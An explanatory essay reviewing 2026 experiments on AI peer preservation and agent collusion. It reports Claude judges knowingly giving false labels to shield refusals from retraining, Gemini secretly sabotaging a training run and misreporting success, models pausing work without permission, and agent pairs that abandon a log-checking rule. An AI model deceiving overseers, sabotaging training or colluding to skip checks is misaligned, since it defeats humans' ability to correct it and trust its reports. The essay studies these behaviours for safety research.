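An AI might also protect another AI from shutdown or retraining, which is called peer preservation. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) contains some evidence of this from simulations. The researchers gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an order involving either mass surveillance or experiments designed to distress other AIs. The judges had to label whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". But the researchers warned the judges in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave this way.

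Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 14 percent for four models from other developers. In their written reasoning, the judges often acknowledged that Claude had refused, then argued that an honest label would have bad consequences. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequences, so that an honest label would help preserve the refusals, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86 to 17 percent and Opus 4.8's from 74 to 3 percent. The transcripts and the correct answer hadn't changed, so the stated consequences must have caused much of the mislabelling.

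Clearer instructions reduced the problem. With a stricter definition of compliance, the Claude judges gave the wrong label in 7 to 23 percent of cases, and most of them refused to give any label much more often. When the judges had the original definition and could formally decline to answer, they mostly declined. Some still gave a false label, including Sonnet 4.6 in 27 percent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 17 percent. Declining would have been honest but would have protected the refusals less than a false label.

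These judges may have given false labels to defend a principle rather than to protect another Claude model. Every transcript showed a Claude model refusing something Claude models tend to consider wrong, and some judges thought the label would affect their own future training. Loyalty to Claude, self-protection and opposition to mass surveillance would all produce the same false label. Researchers could separate these motives by having Claude judge a GPT model that refused for the same reasons, or a Claude model that refused for a trivial one. The difference between developers' models is also weak evidence, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately chose cases that Claude models care about and didn't search as hard for cases that would tempt the others.

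In another simulation, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company. The company planned to alter an AI in a way that might remove its ability to say it withdrew consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it made the alteration have no effect and reported that the training had succeeded, then admitted what it had done when the project leader asked directly. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Many openly paused or changed the work without permission, including Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

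Gemini may have been partly playing a role. In the simulated records, it had already objected twice, and the project leader had then restricted its right to post. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs, more than any other model, that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario partly by trying versions on Gemini, so these rates don't measure how often it would do this in ordinary work.

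The models in these simulations had no deal with the AIs they protected and got nothing from them in return. However, Lynch and colleagues point out that such failures could combine. One AI might sabotage training it objected to, and another might fail to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. The humans relying on the second AI would be no better off than if the two had conspired.

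### Pairs that stopped checking each other's work

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied cooperation over a longer period in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). In each of ten rounds, two agents each complete a task, such as analysing code or extracting data, and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other's complete log. But the logs average 5,289 characters and the agents can send each other only 1,000 per round, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. An agent that follows the rule therefore always rejects the other's work.

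The reward favours accepting. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict, from either of them, that matches whether the work was actually correct. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, report that one model they tested in this game did 87 percent of its tasks correctly. At that rate, accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. The table shows the average number of points that each agent gets per round:

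| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 17.4 | 10 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 2.6 |

An agent that considers only points should accept, because accepting adds 7.4 points whatever the other agent does. The agents share every point, so neither can gain at the other's expense, which means this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They don't need to trust each other or make a deal. The only reason to refuse is the rule, which they were instructed to follow while maximising the reward.

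Across ten models, both agents broke the rule in the same round at least once in 94 percent of the ten-round sequences. Both broke it in 66 percent of all rounds. This behavior took time to develop. Luo and colleagues report that an agent usually followed the rule and then learned that it had rejected correct work. After this had happened a few times, the agent wrote a private note loosening the rule, then began to accept the other's work. In Shi and colleagues' data, all 100 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log.

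Models reached this point in different ways. According to Rzeczpospolita, agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 percent of cases. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually broke the rule first and the other followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two agents most often came to the same conclusion without discussing it.

More capable models were not reliably better at following the rule. On ten of the 50 task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 did the most tasks correctly, but both of its agents broke the rule in 82 percent of rounds. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate, at 14 percent. Luo and colleagues argue that competence makes the problem worse, because an agent that follows the rule is told it was wrong more often when its partner makes fewer mistakes.

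### After the reward stops

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used a shorter version of the game to see what keeps this behaviour going. Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents from each of three models, all of which had already accepted each other's work at least twice without the logs, and continued each game under different conditions. The first four rows of the table show how often both agents accepted, and the last two show how often one agent did:

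| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced: remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced: newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

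The reward started the behaviour, but the agents' memory of earlier rounds was enough to sustain it. Cahyono chose only pairs that had broken the rule fairly quickly, so these rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general.

Loyalty explains little of this. Most remaining agents kept accepting work from a stranger, and telling GPT-6-Luna's agents that their partner was new made no difference. When Cahyono let agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, agents that had been accepting everything rejected nearly all the faulty pieces. Agents running on GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek accepted none of the 45 that each model received, and those running on Gemini accepted 2 of 45. The agents had learned that a summary was good enough, and they stopped relying on summaries once they could get complete logs.

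### Whether collusion has to be secret

Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". *Colosseum* (2026) defines it as some of the agents in a system coordinating towards a hidden goal of their own, and measures the harm to the goal they were given. It also requires evidence from the agents' actions, because agents may discuss a plan without carrying it out. Luo and colleagues count it as collusion whenever both agents accept without the log, even if there is no secrecy or intent to deceive.

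The choice affects what counts:

| | Against the operator's wishes | By agreement | Hidden from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Yes | Yes | Rarely on purpose |
| Pairs that accept unchecked work | Yes | Sometimes | Often not, since agents explained their verdicts |
| Claude models that mislabel refusals | Yes | No | The false label conceals it, but the reasoning reveals it |

The argument for requiring secrecy is that a secret plan suggests the agents know their operators would object, and makes them harder to stop. But when an operator relies on two agents to check each other, the check fails if they side with one another, whether or not they hide it. A monitor that looked only for hidden messages would also miss pairs of agents that openly agree to ignore a rule and sellers that match one another's prices on a public list.

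On the other hand, a definition that requires neither secrecy nor agreement also covers agents that respond to the same incentive independently. Two of Shi and colleagues' agents could each break the rule for points without considering the other. It seems better to call cooperation collusion if the people the agents work for don't want it or if it harms someone else, and to report separately whether the agents agreed on it and whether they hid it. Harm to others needs to be included because two shop owners may be happy that their agents fixed prices.

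### Competing explanations

At least five explanations could account for agents siding with one another. They predict different things:

| Explanation | Cooperation should decrease if |
|---|---|
| The agents share a goal | their goals conflict |
| Developers trained them to collaborate | developers train them differently |
| They are similar | they run on different models |
| They imitate human stories | the wording changes but the payoffs stay the same |
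| They calculate that it pays | it stops paying |

A shared goal fits the OpenAI incident well, and the lack of one explains why copies of one Claude model sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment on a shared server, where their instructions conflicted. But a shared goal in the narrow sense doesn't explain why some of OpenAI's agents put their own tasks at risk, because each was instructed only to complete its own task. For a shared goal to explain that, those agents would have needed to adopt the group's success as a goal.

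Training could have taught them to do so. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why the agents so readily accepted assignments from strangers on the board, though the investigators didn't examine the training. Luo and colleagues show that training can have the opposite effect. They trained a model by rewarding it for basing its verdicts on evidence, regardless of the game's own reward. In new games, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unchecked work fell from 65 to 1 percent, even though the agents saw the same rewards and feedback as before. A trained agent also mostly refused to accept unchecked work when its partner was a copy of the original model without this training.

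Evidence is mixed on whether similar models cooperate more. Models that believe their partner is similar cooperate more in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and Cahyono cites a study in which models from the same family were better at matching each other's choices without communicating. But when Cahyono kept the reward and replaced one agent with a different model, the pair went back to accepting unchecked work within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Pairing a GPT-6-Luna or Gemini agent with a DeepSeek newcomer generally led to more rule-breaking than pairing it with a newcomer of its own model. In this game, how readily the newcomer's model broke the rule mattered more than whether the two models were the same.

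Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about comrades who make sacrifices and machines that rebel. OpenAI's agents wrote about the "collective" and asked one another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. This suggests that their vocabulary came from human writing, but it doesn't explain why they cooperated. If they had been imitating stories about AI uprisings, they would probably have plotted more against humans. They may have been imitating a team of hackers instead. Researchers could test whether imitation explains the cooperation by describing the same choice in dry technical terms and seeing whether agents still volunteered.

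Strategic calculation explains why the rule-breaking in Shi and colleagues' game began, since pairs that never received a reward followed the rule. It doesn't explain why most pairs continued after learning that the reward had stopped. Another result counts against the idea that the agents simply wanted points. When Shi and colleagues rewarded agents just for accepting, joint rule-breaking by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 percent to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. The newspaper's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as making their verdicts more accurate. A reward just for accepting may also have looked to them like an obvious test.

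These explanations can all be partly true. The Claude judges, for example, changed their labels depending on the consequences, so they were calculating. But they were probably trying to protect a value they had acquired in training rather than a reward for themselves.

### Different goals and a human opponent

None of these experiments tested whether AIs with conflicting goals would unite against humans who threatened them all. OpenAI's agents had compatible goals, Shi and colleagues' agents shared all their points, and the models that Claude and Gemini protected had no part in the decision.

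Market experiments come a little closer, because the sellers are rivals. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, as in the pricing experiments described earlier, sellers formed cartels even though each one's only goal was to maximise its own profit. But they could all profit from higher prices, and the buyers in a simulated auction can't shut a seller down or reward it for exposing the others.

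A direct test would give two agents conflicting goals, so that only one could succeed, and have a human operator threaten to replace both. Each agent could help the other resist, stay out of it or report the other for a reward. Researchers could vary how much the goals conflicted, whether the agents ran on the same model, and whether the winner could remove the loser afterwards. If the agents cooperated only when they ran on the same model, similarity would be the more likely cause of their cooperation. If they stopped cooperating when the winner could remove the loser, that would suggest they were considering what would happen after the alliance. But the scenario would have to be convincing, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would under a real threat.
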